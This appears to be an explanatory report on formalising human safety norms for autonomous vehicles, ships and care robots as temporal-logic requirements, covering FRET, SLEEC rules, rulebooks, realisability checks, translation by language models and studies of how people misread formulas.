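The researchers tested the models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. The simpler model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in three cases. The other model generally braked much earlier, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that one model falls short of the standard and the other is too careful.

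Near-crashes make the human drivers look good because, by definition, the driver avoided a crash. However, only three of the 685 events the researchers started from were crashes, so this probably isn't the main reason for the difference. A bigger problem is that the drivers were volunteers who weren't distracted at the time, and nobody had established that they were competent and careful. The test therefore shows that the models don't brake like those drivers, but it doesn't show how a careful driver should brake.

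The 2023 version of the regulation, which they tested, contains both models. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives no figures for the standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with automated vehicles than without them. Anyone testing a vehicle against that standard must still decide how quickly such a driver reacts.

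### Common practice and good practice

The main objection to basing requirements on behaviour is that people often don't do what they ought to. Huang and colleagues found that drivers on free-flowing highways went well above the speed limit, especially where it was low. A minimum speed based on these data would require cars to break the law.

One reply is that common practice sometimes determines what is safe. If everyone passes on the left, passing on the right is dangerous. Huang and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may get hit partly because they behave in ways other drivers don't expect. This is a strong argument for copying conventions such as who goes first, where it matters most that everyone does the same. It is a much weaker argument for copying safety margins, because a car that follows too closely has too little room to stop even if most drivers do the same.

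Another reply is to copy only good performers, but a clean record is weak evidence of good performance when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful navigator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision at each close pass, and a careless one has twice that. After 500 passes, the careful navigator has a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the careless one. An analyst who selected navigators with clean records would therefore keep nearly all the careless ones. Near misses are more frequent and so provide better evidence, provided that people report them or sensors record them.

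The analyst can also ask people to judge behaviour, as the driving experiment did. Drivers who speed may well agree that a slower car is driving more reasonably. But judgements can be as mistaken as habits, and ordinary drivers may miss a danger that an instructor would recognise. If navigators' judgements match their own tracks, the analyst has better evidence of a shared norm, though the navigators could still share a mistake. If the two conflict, she can show the navigators their tracks and ask whether they would defend what they did or what they said.

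A more modest approach is to treat human performance as a minimum. There is no obvious reason to let a machine take 1.15 seconds to start braking because a person does. A machine may also need a wider margin than a person, for instance if it can't communicate with the other ship. Treating human performance as a minimum avoids copying human weaknesses, but it works only where a change in one direction is clearly better, as with seeing further or reacting sooner. It doesn't help with speed or passing distance, which can be too great or too small.

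It also does not settle cases like the radio calls, where practice and official advice conflict. An analyst could require a crewless ship to refuse any proposal to depart from the rules, which follows the advice but may leave another ship with nowhere to go. Or she could let the crewless ship accept such a proposal when a third vessel blocks the normal turn, which follows what the officers did but risks a misunderstanding. Recordings can help her estimate how often each choice would cause trouble, but the regulator should decide, as it should when a panel of experts is split.

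## Writing a norm as a formal requirement

Interviews and recordings leave the analyst with statements in ordinary words, such as the ferry navigator's norm of passing yachts at least half a nautical mile away or slowing to 8 knots, except when another ship is close behind. An analyst can turn a statement like this into something a program can check in six steps:

1. Split it into single obligations. The navigator has two, which are to keep half a mile away where there is room and to slow down where there isn't. A ship can meet one and break the other, so each needs its own verdict.
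2. Name the scope, trigger, response and timing. For slowing down, the scope is the whole voyage, the trigger is a yacht less than half a mile away, the response is a speed of 8 knots or less, and the timing is "for as long as the yacht is that close".
3. Define each predicate by something measurable. "Speed" could mean speed over the ground or through the water. The navigator was worried about her wash, which depends on speed through the water. With a 2-knot current behind her, 8 knots through the water is 10 over the ground.
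4. Replace vague words with numbers. "Right behind me" might become "less than 0.3 nautical miles astern", but only after the analyst has asked her.
5. Add the exceptions.
6. Keep a link to the interview or recording behind the requirement, with the reason for it. If the company buys a ferry that makes less wash, the link shows which number to reconsider.

The result for the second obligation is:

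□ (yacht_distance < 0.5 ∧ ¬ship_close_astern → water_speed ≤ 8)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A ship could satisfy the earlier fog formula by slowing down for only a second, but this one requires the ferry to stay slow while the yacht is near.

Real statements usually need more clarification. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) starts from 14 requirements that an aerospace company supplied for an aircraft engine controller. The first was that "under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". The researchers met the company's specialists for an hour each month over ten months. They learned that "sensor faults" meant a reading that was missing or off by R percent, and that "control objectives" meant three particular measures of how smoothly the engine responds. They also learned of a condition, missing from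 the English, about how far the actual reading was from the intended one. They recorded these details in 28 further requirements, each linked to the general one it came from. They left limits such as R as symbols, which lets a team agree on the structure of a requirement before it has the evidence to choose a value.

### FRET and FRETISH

The tool that Farrell's team used was NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which is free and open source. Its users write in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and draws a diagram of when the requirement applies. The current version, which Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, has seven fields:

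| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | The mode of operation in which the requirement applies | in harbour mode |
| Condition (optional) | What triggers it | upon low_visibility |
| Component | Which system has to comply | Ship |
| Shall | That the sentence is a requirement | shall |
| Probability (optional) | The lowest or highest acceptable chance of success | with probability >= 0.99 |
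| Timing (optional) | When the response has to hold | within 5 minutes |
| Response | What has to be true | satisfy speed <= 8 |

The examples form a complete FRETISH sentence when read from top to bottom. The requirement applies all the time if the user leaves out the scope. If she leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a ship could comply by slowing down hours after the fog has cleared.

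Some of the keywords have narrower meanings than in ordinary English. "Upon" triggers the response only at the moment the condition becomes true, whereas "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition is true. "After 10 minutes" means the response must not hold during the first ten minutes and must hold at the next step. A user who meant "at some point later than that" would get a much stricter requirement than she wanted.

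There are 560 formula templates, one for each combination of scope, condition, probability and timing. Mavridou and colleagues tested the templates on more than 7,000 randomly generated models, comparing each formula's result with one they had worked out separately. The tests showed that their first formula for "in" a mode was wrong because it placed no constraint on a system that never left the mode. They note that someone reading the formula could easily have missed this.

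FRETISH could express 334 of 391 requirements collected mostly from published research. Most of the rest involved timing that the language doesn't support, such as an interval with both an earliest and a latest time. For the same reason, it would not be able to express a navigator's norm of turning back between two and five minutes after passing another ship.

### A robot that helps people dress

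In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used FRET to formalise requirements for a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements that three of them, with other colleagues, had earlier derived from a hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong. An expert on the robot first reviewed all 146 and explained their background. Two researchers then wrote them in FRETISH, and the robot expert and a FRET expert checked every result. The team ended up with 117 unique requirements.

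The team didn't drop the other 29. Splitting requirements increased the total, and merging duplicates reduced it by more. One source requirement, S17, dealt with a user who gets in the robot's way. It called for the robot to track the user's position, alert the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The team split it into three:

- pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision is possible;
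- alert the user on moving out of the robot's range;
- make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision.

The first of these matched S11, which came from a different hazard and required the robot to pause if the user moved while close to it. One FRETISH sentence now covers both: "When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued". The team kept both source labels so that anyone changing the sentence can see that it addresses two hazards.

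Splitting a requirement can change its meaning. The original "and/or" gave designers a choice of responses, whereas three separate requirements make all three compulsory. It also isn't obvious when the robot should pause and when it should make an emergency stop, since both are responses to a possible collision.

Merging can lose meaning too. One source requirement had the robot listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and another had it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same sentence, which requires the robot to stop when it detects speech. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this sentence no longer requires the robot to listen. A robot with a broken microphone would comply, because it never detects speech. An analyst can avoid this by making the trigger "the user is speaking" and writing a separate requirement for detection.

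The robot expert also used experience from laboratory dressing experiments to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 ticks in another (a tick is one step of the model's clock). "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9.

Settling such points took about 10 hours of discussion over ten weeks, or roughly four minutes for each source requirement. The team didn't record how many points came up or how much the answers changed. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours with an aerospace company confirming the meaning of 21 requirements, or nearly an hour and a half each, although their partner had expertise in formal logic. The four-minute figure is therefore an unreliable basis for planning a similar project.

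### From a sentence to a formula

Requirement R103 of the dressing robot shows the whole translation. In the source, the robot had to perform corrective action "in a timely manner when corrective action is required". This is a single obligation, so there is nothing to split. It has no scope, so it always applies. The trigger is that corrective action becomes necessary, the response is that the robot has applied it, and the timing is the expert's 30 seconds. In FRETISH this becomes:

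Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied

FRET then generates the formula. Writing r for "corrective action required", a for "corrective action applied" and X for "at the next step", it is:

□ ((¬r ∧ X r) → X ◇[0,30] a) ∧ (r → ◇[0,30] a)

The first half covers every step at which r is false and the next step makes it true. In that case, a must be true within 30 seconds, counting from that next step. The second half covers the case where r is true at the start, with no earlier step to change from. The logic measures time in steps, so the analyst also has to make each step last one second.

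If corrective action becomes necessary at 100 seconds, a robot that applies it at 125 seconds complies, but one that applies it at 131 seconds does not. The robot that acts at 125 seconds complies even if the need lasts until 500 seconds and it never acts again, because r became true only once. If the analyst had written "whenever" instead of "upon", the robot would have had to keep acting, with gaps of no more than about 30 seconds. The word "when" in the source could mean either, so the analyst has to ask the expert which was intended.

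The formula specifies timing exactly, but someone still has to define r, the condition under which corrective action is necessary, such as when a sleeve catches or the robot pulls with more than a certain force. If the robot's own software determines when r is true, a robot that never detects a caught sleeve will satisfy the formula for the same reason as the one with the broken microphone.

### Exceptions and SLEEC rules

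A FRETISH requirement can include an exception in its condition field, but nested exceptions soon become hard to read. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules express them more naturally, in the form "when this happens, do that, unless...". Researchers call the "unless" parts hedge clauses or defeaters.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse a rule for a robot in a nursing home. When a resident asks it to open the curtains, it opens them, unless the resident is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. In logic this becomes three simple rules:

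- asked and dressed: open the curtains;
- asked, undressed and not highly distressed: leave them closed and explain;
- asked, undressed and highly distressed: open them.

Troquard and colleagues argue that "unless" on its own only switches a rule off. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't specify whether she joins remotely when she is there. Without the "in which case" part, the robot could therefore do anything when the resident is undressed.

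To elicit these rules, philosophers, lawyers, domain experts and others work through a loop that Townsend and co-workers designed. They identify general principles such as privacy, list what the robot can sense and do, and draft a rule. Then they look for conflicts between the rule and the robot's capabilities, and revise the rule until none remain. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains how to connect a principle to a capability by finding a proxy, something the robot can check in place of the principle. For example, asking for the user's assent can stand in for respecting her autonomy, and the robot can check for her assent with speech recognition.

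Two of their rules for a home-care robot conflict:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03, so it can't obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. (Their discussion describes the original ban as three minutes, but the conflict is the same.) The ban then always ends at least a minute before the alarm's deadline.

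This removes the contradiction, but it also shortens the protection for every refusal, so the robot may call against the user's wishes after one minute even when there is no fire. Another solution, keeping the longer ban and adding "unless the smoke alarm sounds", would make an exception only for fires. The stakeholders should choose between the two because they protect the user's refusals differently.

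A second check, which compares the rules with the robot's purpose, revealed a worse problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot could not call for help when the user most needed it. The revised rule requires assent only if the user is responsive. The robot needs a new capability to follow this rule, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, so formalizing a norm can mean changing the robot as well as the rule.

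### Priorities and rulebooks

Exceptions work well for a few rules, but 14 rules form 91 pairs, and any pair might conflict. A rulebook ranks the rules, so each pair doesn't have to be settled separately. The 14 driving rules that Helou's team compared with drivers' judgements were one such rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

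In a rulebook, each rule gives a behaviour a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds a car spends above the limit, or that number multiplied by the car's greatest excess speed. A car that does 50 km/h for 10 seconds scores 10 by the first method and 50 by the second. A car that does 60 km/h for 4 seconds scores 4 and 60. The two methods disagree about which car did better, so the analyst should ask experts which behaviour they would rather see.

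Here is a small conflict, adapted from Censi and colleagues, in which something is blocking part of the lane and 1 means that the car breaks the rule:

| Path | Don't get stuck | Keep clear of the obstacle | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go round, crossing the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If "don't get stuck" ranks highest, stopping is the least preferred option. If keeping clear ranks above staying in lane, the car should go round, and if the order is reversed, it should squeeze past. The analyst can also leave these two rules unranked, which makes either path acceptable. This is useful when the law or expert opinion is unsettled, because the analyst doesn't have to invent a ranking.

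Ships face similar conflicts. In an example from *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), a ship has to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn away for another crossing its path. The collision regulations don't rank these duties, and the paper's method lets regulators leave them unranked.

Strict ranking doesn't allow trade-offs. If maintaining clearance ranks above staying in lane, a car would have to drive on the wrong side of the road for ten seconds to gain one more centimetre of required clearance. Censi and colleagues let the analyst combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, but then someone has to choose the weights.

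A ranking can also contain a controversial norm. In another of their examples, the car can't avoid a collision, and the rulebook gives higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. A driver asked about such cases might rank collisions by how badly they hurt people. That norm may well give the same answer here, but it would give a different one in other situations.

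### Checking that a system could comply

Requirements that are each sensible on their own can be impossible to meet together. Requirements are consistent if they can all hold together in at least one situation. They are realisable only if some system could meet them in every situation they allow for. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) explains the difference with a component that receives a whole number and must output exactly half of it as a whole number. The requirement is consistent, because an input of 2 gives 1, but it isn't realisable, because an input of 3 has no valid output.

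The ferry requirement has the same problem. Suppose the ferry is doing 16 knots and can lose at most 2 knots a minute, and a yacht comes out of a marina a quarter of a mile ahead. The ferry needs four minutes to slow to 8 knots, but the formula requires that speed at once. The analyst could allow four minutes for slowing down, or add the assumption that yachts always come into view further away. With the second option, verification doesn't cover cases where the assumption is false.

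Experts and analysts can easily miss such conflicts. In the flight control system, two requirements for setting the same value clashed when two particular failures happened together. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed. A realisability checker found the conflict, and the experts resolved it by deciding which requirement takes precedence.

Impossible requirements can also make a proof worthless. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes an exercise in which groups of students formalised requirements for the parts of a system and used them to prove that the whole was safe. Every group completed the proof, but in many cases only because they had specified the parts wrongly. Some groups' requirements contradicted each other for certain inputs, and a contradiction logically implies anything, including that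 the system is safe.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realisability checker on the dressing-robot requirements and found that two of them conflicted. One required the robot to confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately. The other required it to use several channels of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. If a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has to confirm it immediately but also use several channels first.

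The team proposed changing the first requirement so that the robot must use several channels before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but don't report the result, so it is unclear whether the change resolved every conflict. The change also weakens the requirement. The original required the robot to confirm, but "before" in FRETISH doesn't require the later event to happen, so a robot that never confirms anything would comply with the new version.

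Other problems also remained:

- In four of the six categories of requirements, the checker found groups that no system could meet at the very first moment, because nobody had stated what is true when the robot starts up. The team left this for future work.
- Among the safety requirements, the checker ran out of time on two groups and crashed on a third. It also timed out on several groups in another category.
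- The checker ignores probabilities, so it treats "detect with a probability of at least 0.9" as "detect".
- The team checked each category separately, so a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement would not have shown up.

We therefore don't know whether any robot could meet all 117 requirements at once. This doesn't make the exercise a failure, because the English text already contained the conflict and lacked the start-up conditions.

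### Requirement patterns

Many requirements have the same structure, so researchers collect requirement patterns, which are templates that an analyst can fill in. "If the battery is low, return to the dock" and "if visibility drops, slow down" both fit a pattern for reacting to a trigger. Of the 334 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues could express, about 70% used just five of the 560 combinations.

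The most useful patterns depend on the kind of work. In the dressing-robot study, 70% of the requirements used "immediately" or "before", because the robot mostly has to react to the user or do things in the right order. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) compares four projects, including the engine controller and a lung ventilator, and found that the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". An analyst working on ships should probably start from other maritime requirements instead of a general list.

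In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) collected 116 requirements from publications about space missions. Existing patterns covered many of them, and they added five new patterns. One of these requires each phase to end eventually with a certain event, which then starts the next phase. The same pattern could describe a harbour departure, with casting off, leaving the channel and reaching open water as the events.

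A pattern helps structure a requirement but can't guarantee that its predicates are right. In one source, a Mars lander had to deploy its parachute once it reached a safe velocity. The FRETISH version fits a standard pattern for an instant reaction, but its condition uses distance instead of velocity. The sources also often left out the timing, so the researchers mostly inferred it from their understanding of the mission. An analyst with access to the experts can ask them instead.

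### Translation by language models

Language models can now translate ordinary English directly into temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and had each model translate every requirement five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand, and the share that were correct ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores probably understate what is possible today.

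The hardest requirement, though not the longest, allowed manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted." This formula places no restriction on override when one of the conditions holds, so a system that permits override when it shouldn't would satisfy it. The models made the mistake that Troquard and colleagues warn about, treating an exception as if it settled what happens in the exceptional case.

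"Unless" also caused trouble in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025). An aircraft's navigation system had to average the readings of two instruments unless it switched to one instrument or regained its GPS signal. Here "unless" meant "until either event happened", but GPT-4o treated the events as conditions that had to be absent from the start. Working alone, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic predicates but often combined them wrongly, and it translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements (44%) correctly.

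Ma and colleagues therefore had the model break each requirement into a tree of smaller parts, which a conventional program assembled into a formula. This raised accuracy on aerospace requirements to 88.4%. FRETISH can serve as a similar intermediate step, and Mavridou and colleagues cite research in which translating through a structured language improved correctness by 18% to 43%. The expert can also check the FRETISH sentence before anyone reads a formula.

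Interviews may contain confidential material that the analyst can't send to an outside company. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tests four small models that run on local computers. Without extra help, the models wrote formulas with the right meaning between 7% and 69% of the time. The paper's tool gives them similar examples, restricts their output to valid formulas and checks for contradictions between requirements. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds the formula by answering a series of multiple-choice questions instead of generating text. It matched or beat the best local language models on three benchmarks while using up to ten times less time and energy.

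Even at 88% accuracy, about 14 formulas in a set of 117 would be wrong, and nothing would mark which ones. Scoring accuracy also assumes that each sentence has one right answer, but Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. If a model picks one reading without comment, the analyst can't tell from the formula that there was a question to put to the expert. It may be more useful to ask a model for every plausible reading and then ask the navigator which one she meant.

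### False precision

One objection to this procedure is that it makes norms look more exact than they are. A robot that took 31 seconds to correct a problem would violate R103, and one that took 29 would satisfy it, but the dressing expert would probably not condemn the slower robot. The 30-second limit also rests on one person's laboratory experience, and the number alone doesn't show readers of a verification report whether it came from one expert's impression or a hundred timed trials.

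However, if a requirement keeps a vague word like "timely", the programmer will have to choose a number anyway, and nobody else may ever see it. Once the number is written down, people can question it. For example, a robot with a 0.9 probability of detecting a possible collision may miss one in ten, and would have only a 12% chance of detecting all of 20 possible collisions. An expert who thought 0.9 sounded high might ask for a higher probability after seeing that figure.

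Analysts can also express the uncertainty in the requirement itself, for example as a range. The expert might say that 20 seconds is certainly acceptable and 40 is certainly too long. A robot that always acts within 20 seconds passes, one that ever takes more than 40 fails, and people judge the cases in between. A range also shows whether the exact limit matters. If the slowest response in testing is 12 seconds, the robot passes with any limit in the range, but if it is 28 seconds, the verdict depends on the limit, and it's worth asking more experts.

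Probabilities suit norms that even good practitioners can't meet every time, but verifying a high probability takes a lot of evidence. A robot has to detect 29 out of 29 possible collisions in independent trials to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of them. It would need about 30,000 trials without a miss to show 99.99%, the figure Mavridou and colleagues give in some requirements for detecting runway intrusions.

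Graded predicates replace true or false with a degree. "Timely" could score 1 up to 20 seconds and then fall steadily to 0 at 40 seconds. A response at 30 seconds scores 0.5 and one at 31 scores 0.45, so one extra second lowers the score slightly instead of changing it from true to false. But the analyst has to choose two numbers instead of one, and whoever approves the robot still has to decide what score is good enough.

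None of these methods improves the evidence behind a number. If the expert was guessing at 30 seconds, she was probably guessing at 20 and 40 too. The link back to the interview at least lets a regulator find out that the numbers were guesses and ask for timed trials before relying on the result.

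## Checking that the formal requirement means what the expert meant

Before anyone relies on a formal requirement, the expert should confirm that it matches her norm. Her signature on the formula is weak evidence of a match, even if an analyst has explained the symbols to her, because people are bad at working out which behaviours a formula allows and tend to approve it anyway.

### How well people judge formulas

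*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic. Sixty-two people, mostly from the general public but including some specialists in formal methods, each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a map and a set of constraints on how the blue team could move. To win, the blue team had to avoid the red players and bring the flag home. Participants had to decide whether every route that met the constraints would win, some permitted route would lose, or no route could meet the constraints.

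On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The constraints guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so a person who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, so they were usually right when the constraints were sound and usually wrong when the constraints allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people may have looked for one winning route and stopped there. Approving faulty constraints is the more dangerous mistake in verification, because a system could then meet its requirements and still behave badly.

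People who knew more about formal methods scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.28. The 13 participants who knew most were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Having a logician approve the requirement alongside the navigator would therefore add less assurance than it seems to. Presenting the constraints as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this with people.

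The game was new to all the participants, and none of them was checking a norm of their own. A navigator knows much better what a ship ought to do, but she would still have to work out what the formula permits, which is what the participants found difficult.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge constraints better if they have to work through examples. Fifty-five people each judged ten sets of constraints. Two groups had to draw routes that met the constraints before answering. They had to draw three winning routes to approve a set, or one losing route to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes met the constraints.

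| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Scores were higher than in the first experiment partly because there were only two possible answers. In the group without checks, 34% of the routes broke the constraints they were supposed to meet. Drawing correct routes didn't necessarily help. When the constraints were faulty, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn routes that complied. Even if three routes win, there may be another that loses. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find the borderline cases and show them to people.

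### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic, which has no numerical time bounds. They started the project after two of them heard a roboticist explain the logic incorrectly to an audience that didn't notice. They then surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had seen the logic before.

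One common misreading concerns "until". Suppose a ship is in fog, and the analyst writes "the ship stays slow until the fog has cleared" as slow U cleared. On this voyage, the fog never clears:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship is slow | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fog has cleared | no | no | no | no |

This ship violates the formal requirement, because p U q requires q to become true eventually and here it never does. Any navigator would nevertheless approve of the ship. Half of the students in one survey, and nine of the 11 in another, missed that q must become true when they translated formulas into English. The analyst can avoid the false alarm by writing □ slow ∨ (slow U cleared), where ∨ means "or".

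"Until" can also cause the opposite error. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. In English this suggests that the motor then stops, but the formula also accepts a robot that leaves its motor running after it arrives.

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out the "always" operator, □. Without it, the formula fog → slow applies only to the first moment of the voyage. A ship that leaves harbour in clear weather satisfies the formula, however fast it later goes in fog.

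Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, ran further surveys, including one of researchers at a symposium on temporal logic. The shares of wrong answers were:

| Task | Symposium researchers | Students before a lecture | Students after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a behaviour meets a formula | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Describe a formula in English | 20% | 48% | 39% |
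| Write a formula from English | 34% | 66% | 63% |

Even the researchers got a third of their formulas wrong. The students' second test was harder than their first, so the lecture probably helped more than these figures show. Every group made the fewest mistakes when judging a single behaviour.

More practice might help too. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that bases its questions on known misreadings and shows learners a behaviour that exposes each mistake. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of the answers were wrong. There was no comparison group, so these figures can't show how much the tutor helps. It seems a good exercise for analysts, but there is little reason for navigators to do it when they could be judging how ships behave instead.

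### Showing the expert behaviours

The analyst can use software to generate voyages that the requirement only just accepts or only just rejects, and play them to the expert as tracks on a chart. FRET includes a simulator for trying out requirements in this way. Another tool, STL Debugger, generates example behaviours from a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that even researchers with backgrounds in logic found it useful for correcting their own formulas for dangerous driving situations.

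For the ferry that has to slow to 8 knots within half a nautical mile of a yacht, the examples might include these, all in a channel too narrow for the ferry to keep further away:

| Distance from yacht (nautical miles) | Speed (knots) | Ship close astern? | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 16 | no | accepts |
| 0.48 | 9 | no | rejects |
| 0.05 | 8 | no | accepts |
| 0.30 | 16 | yes | accepts |

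If the navigator prefers the second pass to the first, the permitted speed should probably fall gradually as the ferry gets closer, rather than all at once at half a mile. She will almost certainly object to the third, in which the ferry passes about 90 metres from the yacht. She never gave a minimum distance, perhaps because no colleague of hers would go that close.

Borderline examples mainly test the numbers in the requirement. The analyst should also include behaviours that satisfy the requirement in a way nobody intended, such as a ship slowing down in fog for one second every four minutes.

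The expert should judge each example before she learns how the formula classifies it. Otherwise the bias towards approval could affect her answer, just as it affects people who read formulas. It also helps not to tell her how many of the examples are violations, and to show her a few of them twice. If she judges the same voyage differently the second time, it is probably a borderline case, and the analyst shouldn't adjust the formula to fit either answer.

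### Translating back and replaying good practice

Another check is to have someone who hasn't seen the expert's original statement translate the formula back into ordinary English. A literal translation is of limited use. For instance, the tutor's software turns one short formula into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues admit is confusing. Language models write more fluently but, like people, they can misread a formula. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, gave students formulas with and without explanations from a language model, then revised their instructions to the model based on what they learned.

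An expert may approve even a clear translation without thinking because it sounds so much like her own words. A navigator might do this with "Near a yacht, the ferry does 8 knots or less." She is much more likely to object if the analyst instead states a consequence of the requirement, such as "In a narrow channel, the ferry may pass a yacht at any distance, provided it does 8 knots or less."

The analyst can also run the requirement on recordings of voyages that experts consider well handled. Each reported violation is a false alarm, a fault in the recording or a lapse that nobody had noticed, and the expert can help decide which. For example, recordings from the Dover Strait would include officers who sensibly agreed to depart from the usual rules. If a requirement wrongly rejects 5% of good voyages, the analyst needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false alarm. However,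 good voyages contain few violations, so this test can't show which violations the requirement misses, and even a requirement that accepted every voyage would pass.

### Choosing between rival formulas

An analyst often has several plausible formulas for one norm, from different readings of an interview or from a language model. She can also create alternatives by applying the common misreadings, for example by removing "always". Only behaviours on which the formulas disagree help the expert choose between them.

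Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK on this principle. It shows the user behaviours that some of the candidates accept and others reject, and the user accepts or rejects each behaviour. PICK drops a candidate after two verdicts against it. If no candidates remain, the analyst learns that either all of them were wrong or the user's verdicts were inconsistent.

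One experiment used regular expressions, which are formal patterns for text such as dates. Some participants read the candidate patterns and chose one, while others classified examples in PICK, either with or without seeing the candidates. Each group had 50 people.

| Problem | Read the candidates | PICK, candidates shown | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
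| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

These are the percentages of people who reached the right answer. For dates, the right answer was to reject every candidate, which few people did when they only read the patterns. The small improvement for variable names could easily be due to chance.

The team also tested PICK with temporal logic, using people who knew almost nothing about it. They did about as well as trained participants had in earlier studies, though comparing the two groups within one study would have given stronger evidence. The typical participant classified 8 behaviours when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine, which a navigator could manage in one sitting. But the participants judged behaviours against a written description, whereas a navigator has to judge them against a norm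 that she may never have put into words.

The second chance for each candidate formula matters because experts make mistakes. Suppose a navigator classifies 13 behaviours and gives the wrong verdict on one in 20. If a single contrary verdict eliminated a formula, she would have a 49% chance of eliminating the right one. If it took two, the chance would fall to 14%. In early trials, PICK eliminated candidates after one contrary verdict, and many participants were left with no candidates.

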